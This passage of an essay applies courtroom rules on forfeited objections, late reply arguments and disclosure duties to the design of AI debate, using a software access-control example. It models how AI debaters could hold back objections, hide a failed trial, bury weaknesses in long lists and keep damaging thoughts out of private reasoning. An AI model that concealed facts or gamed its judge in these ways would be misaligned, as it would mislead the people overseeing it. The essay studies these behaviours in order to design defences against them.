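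Martineau also defends the rule on modern grounds. The best of these is that a party that hears no objection has no reason to collect evidence on the point or try a safer course, and by the time of the appeal, nobody can say what it would have done differently. This argument is weaker for AI debate, because a developer can restart a saved copy of the debate at the turn where the objection should have come, insert the objection, and see how the proposer responds.

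When Martineau wrote, courts still let one kind of party, a state sued in federal court, reserve an objection. The state could keep quiet about its constitutional immunity from such suits, an option Martineau called "heads I win, tails you lose". If it won, it kept the judgment, and if it lost, it could raise the immunity on appeal and have the judgment thrown out.

The critic in the software debate can make the same bet. Suppose that it has a 50% chance of winning if it complains only about the missing test, and a 70% chance if it also raises the ten-minute gap. If it keeps the gap in reserve and loses, it can ask for a new hearing and win there 60% of the time. If it raises everything at once and loses, it has no grounds for a new hearing. Keeping the gap in reserve then gives it a total chance of

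0.50 + 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.80

which is better than 0.70. If the new judge always refuses to hear the late objection, the chance falls to 0.50. If the new judge hears it with probability *q*, the chance is 0.50 + 0.30*q*, and the critic gains by waiting only when *q* is above two thirds. The rule can therefore have quite a few exceptions and still deter the critic, as long as the critic doesn't expect too many.

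Martineau mainly complains that nobody can predict how often American courts will make an exception. In a 1975 Florida appeal, the court refused to consider an error in the jury instructions because the party had not objected at trial, but in a 1976 appeal there, the court reversed a verdict over such an error. Courts often justify an exception as needed to avoid a "miscarriage of justice" without defining the phrase. If it covers any error that would change the result, the rule bars only objections that would have made no difference. Martineau supports the complaint with a long list of conflicting decisions, many of them from different states. The list is good evidence of inconsistency, but a lawyer can learn little about the odds from it because it doesn't show how often courts rule each way. A developer could estimate *q* directly by giving an AI judge a few hundred late objections and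 counting how many it considers.

### A deadline for the critic

Suppose a debate adopts a rule that an objection to a step in the proposer's argument must come in the next turn and name the step, or the judge will disregard it.

In court, a prompt objection lets the trial judge correct a mistake before it does damage. An AI judge normally decides only at the end, so an early objection doesn't fix anything by itself. The designer could let the proposer amend the software in its next turn, for example by adding a line that deletes the stored copy whenever an administrator revokes access. Without a chance to amend, the deadline can still discourage delay, but the debate loses much of the benefit Scalia described.

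The deadline works well against an objection that the critic is holding back. If the proposer's first turn includes the step "each request reads the user's rights from the stored copy", the critic has to raise the ten-minute gap in the second turn or give it up. With the numbers above, waiting would cut its chance of winning from 70% to 50%, so it does better to mention the gap alongside the missing test, and the company learns about both. If the critic ends its turn with a sentence that reserves all further objections, the judge should ignore that sentence, for the same reason that Eid ignored the footnote.

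The rule prevents only some late arguments. If the step appeared in the first turn, the critic can no longer wait until the fourth to raise the gap. But the proposer will make new claims in the third turn, and the critic may attack those in the fourth, when the proposer cannot reply. The critic could even set this up by asking in the second turn why the change is faster, waiting for the proposer to describe the stored copy again in more detail, and then raising the gap as an objection to the new description. If the format gives the proposer the last word instead, the critic cannot object to new claims made in the final turn.

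The deadline could further reward shifting positions. If the proposer waits until the third turn to explain what it meant by "keeps access rights current", the deadline for attacking that claim may already have passed. The designer can prevent this by treating a clarified claim as a new step with a new deadline. Holding debaters to their earlier positions, as courts can do with parties, would also help. In the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2018), the defendant had accepted after his trial that he was guilty if he meant his false statements to reach a bank. On appeal he argued that the statements must actually have reached one. The court wrote that it could have refused to consider this new argument under the doctrine of invited error.

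Like the bar on late arguments, the deadline doesn't stop a proposer from concealing facts. It could even protect a proposer whose failed trial the critic discovers too late. The deadline should therefore run from when the critic could first have known of the problem.

A developer would also have to decide who enforces the deadline. In Johnson's case, the government never argued that the defendant had lost the right to argue about whether the statements reached a bank, so the court considered the issue. Leaving enforcement to the opponent works badly when a late objection comes in the last turn, because the opponent can no longer complain. The judge, or a separate program that compares the turns, would have to check for late objections.

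Courts apply these requirements more strictly to the side that lost. Speir and Mohebbi point out that the party that won at trial may usually defend the judgment on appeal with new arguments, if the record supports them and the other side has a fair chance to respond. The loser needs a preserved objection or a plain error. This rule protects settled results, but in the software debate it would let the proposer add new reasons for a change the judge had approved, while barring the critic from adding new reasons to reject it. A company that worries more about adopting a dangerous change than about losing a good one should not copy this rule.

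### When the critic cannot name the step

If a critic loses any objection it leaves out, it has a reason to raise everything it can think of, including weak points that take the proposer many words to answer. A word limit would curb this, but it could also force the critic to leave out a true objection. The critic would then be in a similar position to the lawyer in Pitchford's case.

Requiring parties to name the step also means that they can point to the right place and still lose the objection. Johnson, who represented himself at trial, had joined a motion asking in what way the alleged statements were made to a federally insured bank. On appeal he argued that the indictment was defective because it didn't allege that the statements had reached such a bank. The Tenth Circuit held that a "naked question", without argument or legal authority, had not preserved the objection, and noted that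 the motion had asked for more detail about the charges, not for their dismissal. The strictness probably made little difference to Johnson, since the court rejected the same theory of the offence when it considered the evidence.

An honest critic may often be able to raise only an incomplete or partly mistaken objection. It might ask what happens to the stored copy when someone loses access, without knowing whether the program handles this elsewhere. Or it might blame the step that stores the copy, when the mistake is in a later step meant to wipe it. A court as strict as the Tenth Circuit might treat the corrected objection as a new one and refuse to hear it.

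Long arguments make this worse. Suppose the proposer defends the change in 40 steps, each with an independent 2% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 40 are right is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%, so the critic can reasonably believe that the argument probably fails. But any step it names is 98% likely to be correct. If the critic can't find the error, it must guess or concede, and a dishonest proposer can exploit this by making its argument longer. An obfuscated argument is an extreme case, because neither debater can feasibly find the flaw. A judge who took the lack of a specific objection as a sign that the argument was sound would get such cases wrong.

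Without the requirement, the critic could preserve an objection with an early, vague remark about "stale data". As a compromise, a question about a named step could preserve an objection for one more turn, by the end of which the critic must say what is wrong. But in the four-turn software debate that turn is the last, so the proposer would need a fifth turn to answer.

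## Why do courts refuse new arguments in a reply brief?

In a US federal appeal, as in a debate of fixed length, one side has the last word, normally the party that lost at trial. The winner has 30 days to answer the loser's opening brief, and the loser then has 21 days to file a reply up to half as long as the opening brief. Nobody may file another brief without the court's permission. According to Mansfield's *The Art of the Effective Reply* (2018), courts now hear fewer appeals in person, so the reply is probably the last thing the judges consider before they decide.

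Mansfield, a government lawyer, warns that lawyers may be tempted to save an argument for the reply because the other side probably can't respond. He compares a proper reply to the questions a lawyer asks a friendly witness after cross-examination. Those questions are normally limited to what came up in the cross-examination, and a reply should be limited to what came up in the opposing brief. Most courts ignore anything else. The Fifth Circuit's *Dixon v. Toyota Motor Credit Corporation* (2015) states the rule: "Arguments raised for the first time in a reply brief are waived." Strictly, this is forfeiture rather than waiver, because the court doesn't ask whether the party left the argument out on purpose.

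### An argument nobody has tested

In *Capital Development Affiliates LLC v. Thigpen*, reproduced on FindLaw, the Tenth Circuit gave two reasons for generally refusing new arguments in a reply brief. The opposing party can no longer answer in writing, and without an answer the court risks an "improvident or ill-advised opinion", because it relies on the parties to sharpen the issues. Zealand Thigpen had guaranteed his company's debts and lost when a creditor sued him. He appealed without a lawyer, and his opening brief mostly referred the judges to a brief from the trial court. He copied part of that brief into his reply, but the Tenth Circuit refused to consider it.

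The court's need to hear the other side's answer is a better reason to copy the rule in AI debate than fairness to the parties, which hardly matters there. A weak AI judge depends on that answer more than a panel of appeal judges does, because the panel can look up the law and spot a bad argument without help, which a weak AI judge often can't do.

Thigpen's arguments were hardly a surprise to the creditor, who had already faced them at trial. But Thigpen had not explained why the trial judge was wrong to reject them, which is the purpose of an appeal.

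A court can also refuse an argument in a reply brief that responds to something the other side wrote. In the Tenth Circuit's *United States v. Elliott* (2025), the trial judge ordered Lance Elliott, who had attacked several people at a pool party, to pay $1,600 to a co-worker who saw the fight but wasn't physically hurt. On appeal, Elliott argued that the law covered only people with bodily injuries. Because he hadn't objected at trial, he had to show plain error, but his opening brief didn't try to. After the government pointed this out, he argued plain error in his reply, and the court refused to hear it.

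The judges contrasted an earlier case in which a defendant argued in his opening brief that he *had* objected at trial. The government disagreed, and the court let him argue plain error in his reply as a fallback. Elliott's reply also responded to the government's brief, but he was supplying something his opening brief should have included, while the earlier defendant was defending a position he had already taken. The court can excuse such an omission if the error is obvious enough, but only if the other side gets a chance to be heard.

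The rule can be hard on people who don't know how courts work. In *United States v. Aguilar Plascencia* (Tenth Circuit, January 2025), a prisoner had asked a trial court to set aside his drug conviction. He wrote that his lawyer had failed to file a motion to suppress evidence and had misled him about his likely sentence, and that the government had broken a plea agreement. In his reply he added that the police had lacked probable cause, that a search was unlawful, and that his lawyer should have tried to withdraw his guilty plea. The trial court refused to consider the new claims. He explained that the court's form had told him not to "argue or cite law".

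The appeal judges answered that the instruction excused him only from citing legal authority. He still had to tell the court what his argument was, and the form allowed him to put legal arguments in a separate memorandum. This is a fair reading of the form, but a prisoner without a lawyer could easily read it differently. An unlawful search is also the usual reason for a motion to suppress, so his claim about the search was close to one he had made on time. The three-page order doesn't discuss the connection. A developer who tells a debater to be brief in its first turn and then disregards whatever it left out would set a similar trap.

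### A new argument or more detail?

The US patent office has a written version of the rule. Anyone who thinks a patent covers an obvious invention can petition the office's Patent Trial and Appeal Board to cancel it. The Board decides whether to take the case, the patent's owner responds, the challenger replies, and the owner may file a final "sur-reply". Under the regulation 37 CFR 42.23(b), which FindLaw's *Oppositions, replies, and sur-replies* reproduces, a reply "may only respond" to the owner's arguments or to the Board's decision to take the case. The owner can answer a late argument in the sur-reply, which may respond only to the reply and can't include new evidence except the transcript of a reply witness's cross-examination.

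The Board has trouble deciding what counts as new. In the Federal Circuit's *Google LLC v. MindbaseHQ, LLC* (2025), Google had challenged two database patents. It argued in its petition that a skilled person would have tidied up an earlier database using four conditions from a 1985 guide, and would have carried out the patented steps in doing so. When the Board took the case, it doubted that the guide taught some of those steps. Google explained in its reply how the guide taught them, and its expert supplied drawings of what he had previously described in words. The Board refused to consider the explanation or the drawings, partly because they were "significantly more detailed" than the petition.

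The appeal court held that the Board was wrong. Google had relied on the same theory and the same passages throughout, and a reply may add detail if it responds to the other side and doesn't make a new argument. It didn't matter that Google could have included the detail in its petition. This seems right for debates too, because a debater can foresee most objections, and a rule against anything it could have said earlier would make it fill its first turn with answers to objections nobody had raised.

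Less than three months later, the Federal Circuit decided a harder case, *Samsung Electronics Co., Ltd. v. Power2B, Inc.* (2025). Samsung argued that two patents on pen-operated devices combined two older inventions in an obvious way. One was a notebook computer with a screen that responded to a pen. The other was a light pen that worked with a flat plate that had light sensors along its edges. The petition described the screen as "compatible with" the plate, and Samsung's expert wrote that the screen could be used "as" the plate. Power2B responded that Samsung had left out the plate, and that the light pen wouldn't work without it. Samsung replied that the plate went on top of the screen, and its expert explained that "with" would have been more precise than "as".

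The Board considered this a new combination, and the court upheld its decision two to one. Judge Stoll, joined by Judge Stark, wrote that Samsung could have said unambiguously in its petitions that the plate went on top. Judge Dyk dissented. He thought Samsung had been quite clear, since the petitions mentioned the plate repeatedly. Power2B had even acknowledged that a skilled reader would expect the plate to sit on top of a display. One of the Board's judges had also dissented. Dyk and Stark had both been on the panel that agreed unanimously about Google's reply.

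The majority asked only whether the Board's reading was reasonable, and accepted that some passages supported Samsung, so the decision is weak evidence that the reply really was new. It does show how the rule can deal with a shifting position. Like the proposer's "keeps access rights current", "compatible with" was ambiguous. It could mean either design, and Samsung settled on one meaning after Power2B attacked the other. The Board didn't have to decide whether Samsung had been careless or deliberately evasive.

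A party must still be able to answer whatever its opponent adds later. IPWatchdog's *Federal Circuit Vacates and Remands PTAB Decision* (2026) reports that a patent owner proposed a new reading of its patent after the Patent Trial and Appeal Board had taken the case. The Board adopted that reading and did not let Apple, the challenger, respond. The appeal court sent the case back because Apple had not had an adequate opportunity to respond.

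### Rebuttals in competitive debate

Debating leagues have a similar rule. Under the by-laws of the NPDA (2018), an American college debating association, speakers may introduce new arguments in their long "constructive" speeches but not in the shorter rebuttals at the end. They may still add examples, analysis and analogies to support earlier arguments. The one exception is for the debate's closing speaker, who may use new arguments to refute points from the opposition's last constructive speech. The opposition gives that speech and its rebuttal back to back, so the closing speaker's side has no earlier chance to answer.

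A debater who thinks the opponent has broken the rule can interrupt with a point of order. Under the *Round Rules* of NPDL, a high-school debate league, each side then has 15 seconds to say whether the argument is new. Judges should disregard new arguments even if nobody objects, so a debater gains nothing when the opponent fails to notice one.

The NCFCA, another school league, trains its judges to disregard new lines of argument in rebuttals but has no written rule against them. Schumacher explains in *New Arguments in Rebuttals* that the league's officials don't see the whole debate and could not enforce a rule fairly or in time. In Schumacher's example, a team argues that a plan would harm the environment, favour certain groups and lengthen waiting times, then adds in its rebuttal that the plan would also offend an ally. After judging hundreds of debates, Schumacher thinks that most such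 cases come from inexperience, misunderstanding or poor organisation. The same may be true of AI models only prompted to debate, but it will be less true of models trained to win if late arguments help them win.

Some AI debaters have received nearly the opposite instruction. In a prompt from *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters were told they would gain points for new arguments and lose points for repeating old ones.

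### A rule for the last turn

For AI debate, the rule might read: *In the last turn, a debater may answer what the opponent said in the turn before, and may add detail to an objection it has already made. The judge disregards any other objection.*

Suppose that in the software debate the critic uses its first turn to complain that no test shows what happens when the stored copy of users' access rights gets old. The proposer answers that another of the company's programs has used the same code for a year without trouble. The critic then has the last turn, and might write any of these:

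| The critic's last message | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "The change also writes everyone's access rights to a log that all staff can read." | New, so the judge disregards it | Nobody has mentioned logs |
| "The other program refreshes its copy every second, not every ten minutes." | Responsive, so the judge considers it | It answers a claim that the proposer has only just made |
| "When an administrator revokes someone's access, that person can still open files for ten minutes." | Disputed | It could be a new security objection or the details of the old complaint |

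The company will lose the message about the log, even if it is true and serious. If the message about the other program is false, the proposer won't be able to correct it. The rule therefore lets the critic respond to anything in the proposer's second turn without the proposer being able to answer. The designer could limit this by also barring new evidence, as Liu and colleagues did in their detective-story debates. The critic then couldn't mention how often the other program refreshes its copy unless the judge already had that program's code.

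The disputed message matters most because it describes the flaw in the change. The critic can argue, as Google did, that its theory is the same as before: old data causes trouble. The proposer can argue that it was answering a complaint about testing. If the critic had mentioned revoked access, the proposer would have explained whether the program wipes the stored copy.

The proposer has the better argument if the critic already knew about the gap, since critics could otherwise evade the rule by making a vague complaint early. But the judge can't see what the critic knew, and an honest critic may have worked out the consequence only later, especially if the first turn was short. Kenton and colleagues found that their word limits of up to 150 words kept critics from explaining themselves clearly.

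A developer could check whether the objection was new by rerunning the debate with the critic raising the ten-minute gap in its first turn. If the proposer's answer changes completely, the objection was probably new. But the developer would then have the proposer's answer to it, and might as well show that to the judge.

### Who decides, and how often they will be wrong

The judge could check the last message for new objections itself, but it would have to read them first and may then be unable to ignore them. A separate model could check the message and delete any new objections before the judge sees the transcript. Courts can rarely do this, because the judges who rule that an argument is late usually also decide the case.

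The separate model would need to keep track of the arguments. *Strategic Planning and Rationalizing on Trees Make LLMs Better Debaters* (2025) describes a system that keeps notes as a tree to help an AI debater plan its next speech. Each new claim gets its own entry, and each attack on a claim goes underneath it. A program with such notes could give the log its own entry and put the message about refresh times under the proposer's latest claim. It would place the ten-minute gap according to how it had summarised the critic's first turn. The gap would look new if the summary was "no test", but would look like more detail if the summary was "old data may cause trouble".

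A weak model can probably recognise that an objection about logs is new when nobody has mentioned logs, even if it can't tell whether the objection is true. To decide whether the ten-minute gap is a new argument, it has to understand how stored data relates to revoked access, and it may need the debaters to explain that. Patent judges with technical expertise got Google's reply wrong and disagreed about Samsung's. Carro and colleagues didn't ask their weaker AI judges to spot new arguments, but those judges gained so little from debate that there is little reason to trust them with close cases.

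With the win rates used earlier for a critic deciding whether to wait, a classifier that catches just over half of the critic's late objections is enough to deter delay. But a mediocre classifier also hurts honest critics by excluding many proper responses, and these mistakes become a larger share of its exclusions as the rule deters more delay. Suppose that 20 of 100 last turns contain a new objection, the other 80 only respond, and the classifier is right 75% of the time about both kinds. It excludes 15 new objections and 20 proper responses. If critics then learn not to save objections, and only four of the next 100 last turns contain a new one, the classifier excludes three new objections and 24 proper responses.

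In the software debate, wrongly excluding a true response can lead the company to adopt a dangerous change. Wrongly admitting a false objection can lead it to reject a good change, which usually does less harm because someone can propose the change again. The classifier should therefore exclude a message only when it is clearly new. If it catches 60% of new objections and wrongly excludes 5% of responses, it would exclude 12 new objections and four responses in the first 100 debates. The critic would still not gain on average by holding back an objection. But a trained critic may learn to disguise its late objections as details of earlier ones, so the developer should measure how many disguised objections the classifier catches.

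### Silence and the first word

The rule does not help reveal the proposer's failed trial, and it can even reward the proposer for saying less. If the proposer claims in its second turn that trials found no problems, the critic may challenge that claim in the last turn. But if the proposer never mentions trials, the judge disregards a question about them because it is new.

The rule also favors whoever frames the debate early. Mansfield quotes advice that lawyers should not adopt the other side's order of issues in a reply, because that gives up the advantage of framing the argument. In an appeal, the same party speaks first and last, and the rule reduces its advantage from speaking last but not from speaking first. Kenton and colleagues tested a debate format with the same order, in which the proposer writes a solution, the critic attacks it and the proposer rebuts the attack.

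In the four-turn software debate, the critic can raise new objections only in its first turn, but the proposer's opening influences which ones it raises. If the opening describes the gain in speed at length and mentions the stored copy only in passing, the critic may spend its first turn disputing the speed and look closely at the stored copy only when it can no longer add objections.

In Public Forum, a competitive debate format in the NSDA's *High School Unified Manual* (2025), the winner of a coin toss chooses either a side or a place in the speaking order, and the loser makes the other choice. A coin toss wouldn't help much in the software debate, because the critic can't attack the change until someone has described it. But the company could write that description, so that the proposer doesn't choose where the critic looks first.

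## What must a party disclose even when it would rather stay silent?

A deadline or a bar on new arguments can't make a party reveal a fact it never means to mention, such as the proposer's failed trial with the dismissed employee's account. Courts rely on duties to disclose for such facts. These range from a narrow duty in most civil lawsuits to a broad one for lawyers who appear before a judge without an opponent.

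### What each side must volunteer

Early in a federal lawsuit, each party must hand over certain information without waiting for a request. Rule 26(a)(1), reproduced in the University of Iowa's *Title V. Disclosures and Discovery (Rules 26-37)*, covers the witnesses and documents that a party "may use to support its claims or defenses", its calculation of damages, and any relevant insurance policy. A party must disclose these on time even if it is still investigating or the other side has disclosed nothing. But it doesn't have to volunteer a document that only hurts its case.

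The duty was broader until 2000, when the committee that drafts the federal rules narrowed it. According to the committee's note in Justia's *Rule 26*, parties no longer have to disclose witnesses or documents they don't intend to use, "whether favorable or unfavorable". The committee mainly wanted a uniform national rule. The earlier version had allowed courts to opt out, some districts had strongly opposed it, and practice had come to vary widely. The change is therefore little evidence that the broader duty failed to bring out harmful facts. A developer could impose such a duty in AI debate without the debaters' consent.

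A party that fails to disclose something usually can't use it later. Rule 37(c)(1) makes an exception if the failure was "substantially justified" or harmless, for instance if a party left out a witness everyone already knew about. In *EQT Production Company v. Magnum Hunter Production, Inc* (2017), the Eastern District of Kentucky set out five factors for applying the exception: how much the evidence surprises the other side, whether that side can recover from the surprise, how much the evidence would disrupt the trial, how important the evidence is, and why the party failed to disclose it.

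The threat of exclusion gives a party good reason to disclose evidence that helps its case, but no reason to disclose evidence that hurts it. The committee acknowledged this when it introduced the sanction in 1993, writing in its note (in Justia's *Rule 37*) that exclusion is "not an effective incentive" to reveal information that supports the other side.

Suppose, as before, that the proposer wins 70% of the time if the failed trial stays hidden and 30% if it comes out. Forbidding the proposer to mention the trial leaves its chance at 70%. It isn't enough to show the judge the trial whenever someone discovers it, because a proposer caught hiding the trial then has the same 30% chance as one that admitted it. The proposer has to end up worse off for hiding it. Suppose the judge also learns of the concealment, and this cuts the proposer's chance to 20%. If *d* is the probability of discovery,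 a proposer that hides the trial wins with probability

0.70(1 − *d*) + 0.20*d* = 0.70 − 0.50*d*

A proposer then gains by hiding the trial unless *d* is at least 0.8. If a proposer caught hiding something automatically loses, the threshold falls to about 0.57. Courts have sanctions of both kinds. They can tell the jury about the failure to disclose, treat a disputed fact as proved, or decide the whole case against the party. But exclusion is automatic, while a judge imposes these sanctions only after learning of the failure and deciding that it deserves them.

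### What comes out when the opponent asks

In civil cases, harmful facts come out mainly because the opponent asks for them. Each side may send the other up to 25 written questions, which the other must answer fully and under oath. Each side may also demand documents relevant to either side's case, if the burden is proportionate, and ask the other to admit that a statement is true. If the other side doesn't answer or object within 30 days, the statement counts as admitted. A party may say it doesn't know only after making a reasonable inquiry.

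Courts treat an evasive answer as a failure to answer. If the critic asked about failed trials and the proposer replied that testing had gone "largely as expected", a court could order it to answer properly. If the failure had occurred in a simulation, the proposer also couldn't answer "none" by arguing that a simulation isn't a trial. Under the 1993 note, parties should not read requests in an "artificially restrictive or hypertechnical manner".

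Rule 26(e) requires a party to correct a disclosure or an answer that turns out to be materially wrong or incomplete. If the proposer truthfully said that it had run no trials and then ran the failed one, it would have to tell the critic, unless the critic already knew. But if the critic never asked about trials, there may be no answer to correct. The system depends on an opponent who knows what to ask for. Lawyers have months to work out their questions and can follow up with a second set, while a critic in a four-turn debate has only one chance to ask and still get an answer.

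### When evidence disappears

If a party destroys a harmful document before anyone asks for it, a court can tell the jury to presume that the document was unfavourable. This is called an *adverse inference*, and it is similar to a buyer assuming that an unlabelled box is empty.

Federal appeal courts used to disagree about whether a party's careless destruction of evidence was enough to infer that the evidence would have hurt its case. *Rule 37(e)* (2015) lists several that had allowed this inference. Since December 2015, a court can draw it from lost electronic information only if it first finds that the party intended to keep the information from its opponent. If the loss was careless, the court can only take measures to repair the harm to the other side. The change didn't affect physical evidence.

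The committee, as quoted by the legal software company Logikcull, reasoned that someone who destroys evidence to keep it out of court probably thinks it is damaging, while negligence "does not logically support that inference". This seems right, because a program that deletes every log after a week loses good and bad results alike, so nobody can tell from a missing log what was in it. The rule has worked less well in practice. Logikcull complains that neither the rule nor the committee's notes define intent, and *Amended Rule 37(e)* counts more than 60 decisions that ignored the rule, often without explanation.

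A developer can avoid most of this by storing debate records where the debaters can't delete them. An adverse inference would then be useful mainly when the record shows that the proposer ran a trial but not how it ended.

### Duties that reach harmful facts

Prosecutors have to disclose more than parties to a civil case. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), John Brady and his companion, Boblit, had both been convicted of murder, and Brady had been sentenced to death. Prosecutors had withheld a statement in which Boblit confessed to the actual killing. The US Supreme Court held that prosecutors violate due process if they withhold favourable evidence that the defendant has requested and that is "material either to guilt or to punishment". According to the summary of the decision reprinted by the North Carolina Bar Association (2023), this applies even if the prosecutor acted in good faith. FindLaw's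 *Brady v. Maryland Case Summary* explains that the confession would not have changed the murder verdict but could have affected the jury's decision on the death penalty. Brady therefore got a new trial on his punishment only.

The court later dropped the need for a request. In *United States v. Bagley* (1985), it treated evidence as material if there is a reasonable probability that disclosing it would have changed the result. Appeal judges can apply this test once the case is over, but a prosecutor has to apply it in advance, while trying to win. An AI proposer would have the same difficulty, and would gain by concluding that the failed trial was a fluke. A debate rule should set a lower threshold, such as requiring disclosure of any result the critic could use.

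Lawyers also owe duties directly to the court. The American Bar Association sets these out in its Model Rules of Professional Conduct, which states adopt with variations. Under Rule 3.3(a)(2), a lawyer must cite law from the controlling jurisdiction that the lawyer knows to be directly against the client, if the opponent hasn't cited it. In the version North Dakota Courts publish, this duty lasts until the court decides the issue or the lawyer withdraws. The duty covers only law, not facts. In the software debate, the nearest equivalent would be a duty to cite the company's own security policy. If the policy requires the program to shut out dismissed employees within one minute and the critic has overlooked this, the proposer would have to mention it. A developer could easily check whether the proposer had done so, because the policy is already on file.

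The broadest duty applies in an *ex parte* proceeding, where the opponent is absent, for example when a lawyer asks for an emergency order before the other side has heard about the case. Rule 3.3(d), which the Nebraska Judicial Branch reproduces, requires the lawyer to give the court all the material facts it needs for an informed decision, including facts that harm the client. The reason, according to *IV. Candor in Ex Parte Proceedings*, is that the judge is "wholly dependent on the lawyer who appears".

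A judge who hears from a single AI adviser is equally dependent on it. Researchers often use such an adviser as a baseline for debate but don't usually give it a duty like this. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) assigned the adviser to argue either that a claim was true or that it was false. The adviser presented its case, answered the judge's questions and then gave its final evidence. In feedback sessions for participants in Michael and colleagues' experiment, one tip was that an adviser defending the wrong answer, if asked for evidence on the other side, could simply say that the text contained none. A lawyer appearing alone who did this would break Rule 3.3(d).

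Some of debate's measured advantage over a single adviser may therefore come from using an adviser that is free to mislead. An adviser told to report the facts on both sides would be a tougher comparison. But developers turn to debate because they can't be sure that a very capable model will follow an instruction to be honest. Courts have a similar worry about lawyers, but a lawyer who hides a fact risks losing their licence if it comes out.

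The duty also has a limit that AI debate shouldn't copy. *When Is Disclosure of 'Bad Facts' Required?* reports on a New York ethics opinion that treats disclosure as an exception to a lawyer's duty to argue for the client. The duty to disclose doesn't apply when the opponent is present without a lawyer, because the hearing isn't *ex parte*, even though such an opponent may be unable to find or explain the missing facts. A critic with no access to the proposer's trials is in much the same position.

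| Duty | Would it make the proposer reveal the failed trial? |
|---|---|
| Disclose material for one's own case (Rule 26(a)(1)) | No, because the proposer won't use it |
| Answer the opponent's requests | Only if the critic asks |
| Correct earlier answers (Rule 26(e)) | Only if the trial makes an earlier answer wrong or incomplete |
| Disclose evidence that favours a defendant (*Brady*) | Yes, if it would probably be material |
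| Cite adverse law (Rule 3.3(a)(2)) | No, because the trial is a fact |
| Give all material facts when no opponent is present (Rule 3.3(d)) | Yes, but not once a critic takes part |

### Lawyers' notes and private reasoning

Courts protect a lawyer's own analysis of a case. Under Rule 26(b)(3), a party normally can't obtain documents that the other side prepared for the lawsuit. It may get some of them if it has a substantial need and no reasonable alternative, but the court must still protect the lawyer's "mental impressions, conclusions, opinions, or legal theories". A 1970 committee note suggests that courts may have to order a party to hand over a document with parts deleted. The protection covers what is in the file, so a party may still have to state its position in answer to a written question, even if the memo explaining that position stays confidential. A party that withholds a document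 on these grounds must say so and describe the document well enough for the other side to assess whether the protection applies.

In *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947), the Supreme Court worried that lawyers would stop writing things down if their working notes were not protected from disclosure to the other side. AI debaters that reason in a private text before each visible turn could react in the same way. If the developer shows this text to the critic, or penalises the proposer for what it contains, training may teach the proposer to keep damaging thoughts out of it. The developer would then lose one of the few ways to see what the proposer had noticed.

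Courts separate facts from analysis when deciding what a party must disclose, but a useful rule for AI debate has to go further. Under the courts' approach, the proposer would have to give the critic the result of its trial run, but not its private view of which objections would most damage its case. But the proposer might discover the ten-minute gap without a trial run, just by thinking about how the stored copy works. A court would probably treat this discovery as analysis, although it is what the company most needs to know. The debate rule therefore has to require the proposer to state the conclusion, even if its reasoning stays private.

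### Disclosure rules for a debate

One possible rule is: *The proposer's first turn must list every weakness it knows of, including any result that the critic could use. If it learns of another, it must add it in its next turn.*

With the win rates above, an honest proposer that obeys the disclosure rule lowers its chance of winning from 70% to 30%. The designer can reduce this loss by letting the proposer fix a weakness that it discloses. Suppose a proposer that reveals the failed trial and adds a line to wipe the stored copy wins 60% of the time. If a proposer caught hiding the trial still wins 20% of the time, hiding it now improves the proposer's chance of winning only when the chance of discovery is below 20%, compared with 80% before. The fix also makes the company's program safer.

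A shared pool of evidence would depend less on the proposer's cooperation. Whenever either debater runs a trial, searches the code or opens a document, the result would go automatically into a file that both can read. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* gave its debaters reference sources to cite, but a pool would also include whatever they found themselves. Both could then see the failed trial, as well as any test showing that the program already wipes the copy, which a critic might otherwise conceal. The pool can't include what a debater works out without using a tool.

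A duty to answer direct questions could help with that. The critic or the judge might ask, "Do you know of any case in which someone could open a file after losing access?" The proposer would have to answer yes and give details, answer no, or say that it doesn't know and describe where it looked. As with requests for admission in court, the judge would treat a missing or evasive answer as a yes. A proposer could then hide the gap only by making a specific false statement, which a developer can check more easily than silence. The developer could also ask a saved copy of the proposer the same question.

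Some judges have tried informal versions of this. In 2023, Michael and colleagues collected advice for judges facing AI debaters. One suggestion was to threaten to vote against any debater that replied with anything except quotations. Another was to ask for a summary of the whole story, because a model defending a wrong answer might give away the right one. According to the advice, models made this slip because of how they had been trained. A debater trained to win would probably learn to avoid it.

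Federal disclosure rules let a party withhold evidence that it will use only to discredit a witness. This exception is worth copying for the critic. If the critic has found the failed trial, it could ask its question without mentioning the trial, then produce the record if the proposer lies. This would require another turn, and the critic should have to reveal the trial before the debate ends even if the proposer answers truthfully. Otherwise the exception would give the critic another way to reserve an objection.

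### Checking compliance

Courts often can't tell how well a disclosure rule works, because nobody has a list of what the parties left out. Lee and Cantone, in *Pilot Project for Discovery Protocols for Employment Cases Alleging Diverse Action*, studied cases in which judges required both sides to exchange certain information early. They couldn't determine how often the parties complied, but some parties had clearly delayed the exchange while they tried to settle. They also warned against attributing any differences in outcome to the project, because the cases weren't randomly assigned.

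An AI developer could test disclosure by planting a failed trial in the proposer's records in 200 debates, keeping it out of the shared pool, and counting how often the proposer lists it. A capable proposer may learn to recognise planted trials and disclose only those. Using real failures from earlier projects could make them harder to recognise, but the test would still cover only facts that someone had recorded.

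The developer can also set penalties larger than the loss of one debate. Suppose a win is worth 1 point and a loss 0, and the developer catches a hidden trial only 10% of the time. Hiding the trial earns 0.63 points on average before any penalty, compared with 0.30 for disclosing it without a chance to fix the problem. A penalty of more than 3.3 points for each discovery would make hiding the trial worse than disclosing it.

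Such a large penalty is dangerous if the developer can't distinguish concealment from an honest oversight. In court, a lawyer who signs a disclosure certifies that it is complete and correct to the best of their knowledge "formed after a reasonable inquiry", so an honest mistake doesn't automatically break the rule. It is much less clear what an AI model knows. The developer can fairly safely penalise a model for withholding a fact that appears in its private text or its records. If the model could have worked out the ten-minute gap but there is no sign that it did, the developer should not penalise it for concealment.

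### Too much disclosure

A proposer can avoid the penalty by listing everything. Suppose it lists 60 weaknesses, most of them as trivial as an untidy comment in the code, and puts the ten-minute gap 47th. It has disclosed the gap, but a critic with time to examine only ten items at random has a one-in-six chance of reaching it. Short turns make such a long list impractical. Carro and colleagues, for example, limited their debaters to 100 words per turn to hold the attention of human judges.

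Under Rule 34, a party producing documents must either organise and label them to match the request or produce them as it normally keeps them. The second option allows a company with disorganised files to hand them over in that state. Rule 33 is stricter about written questions. A party may answer by pointing to its records only if finding the answer there would be about as much work for either side, and it must identify the records to search.

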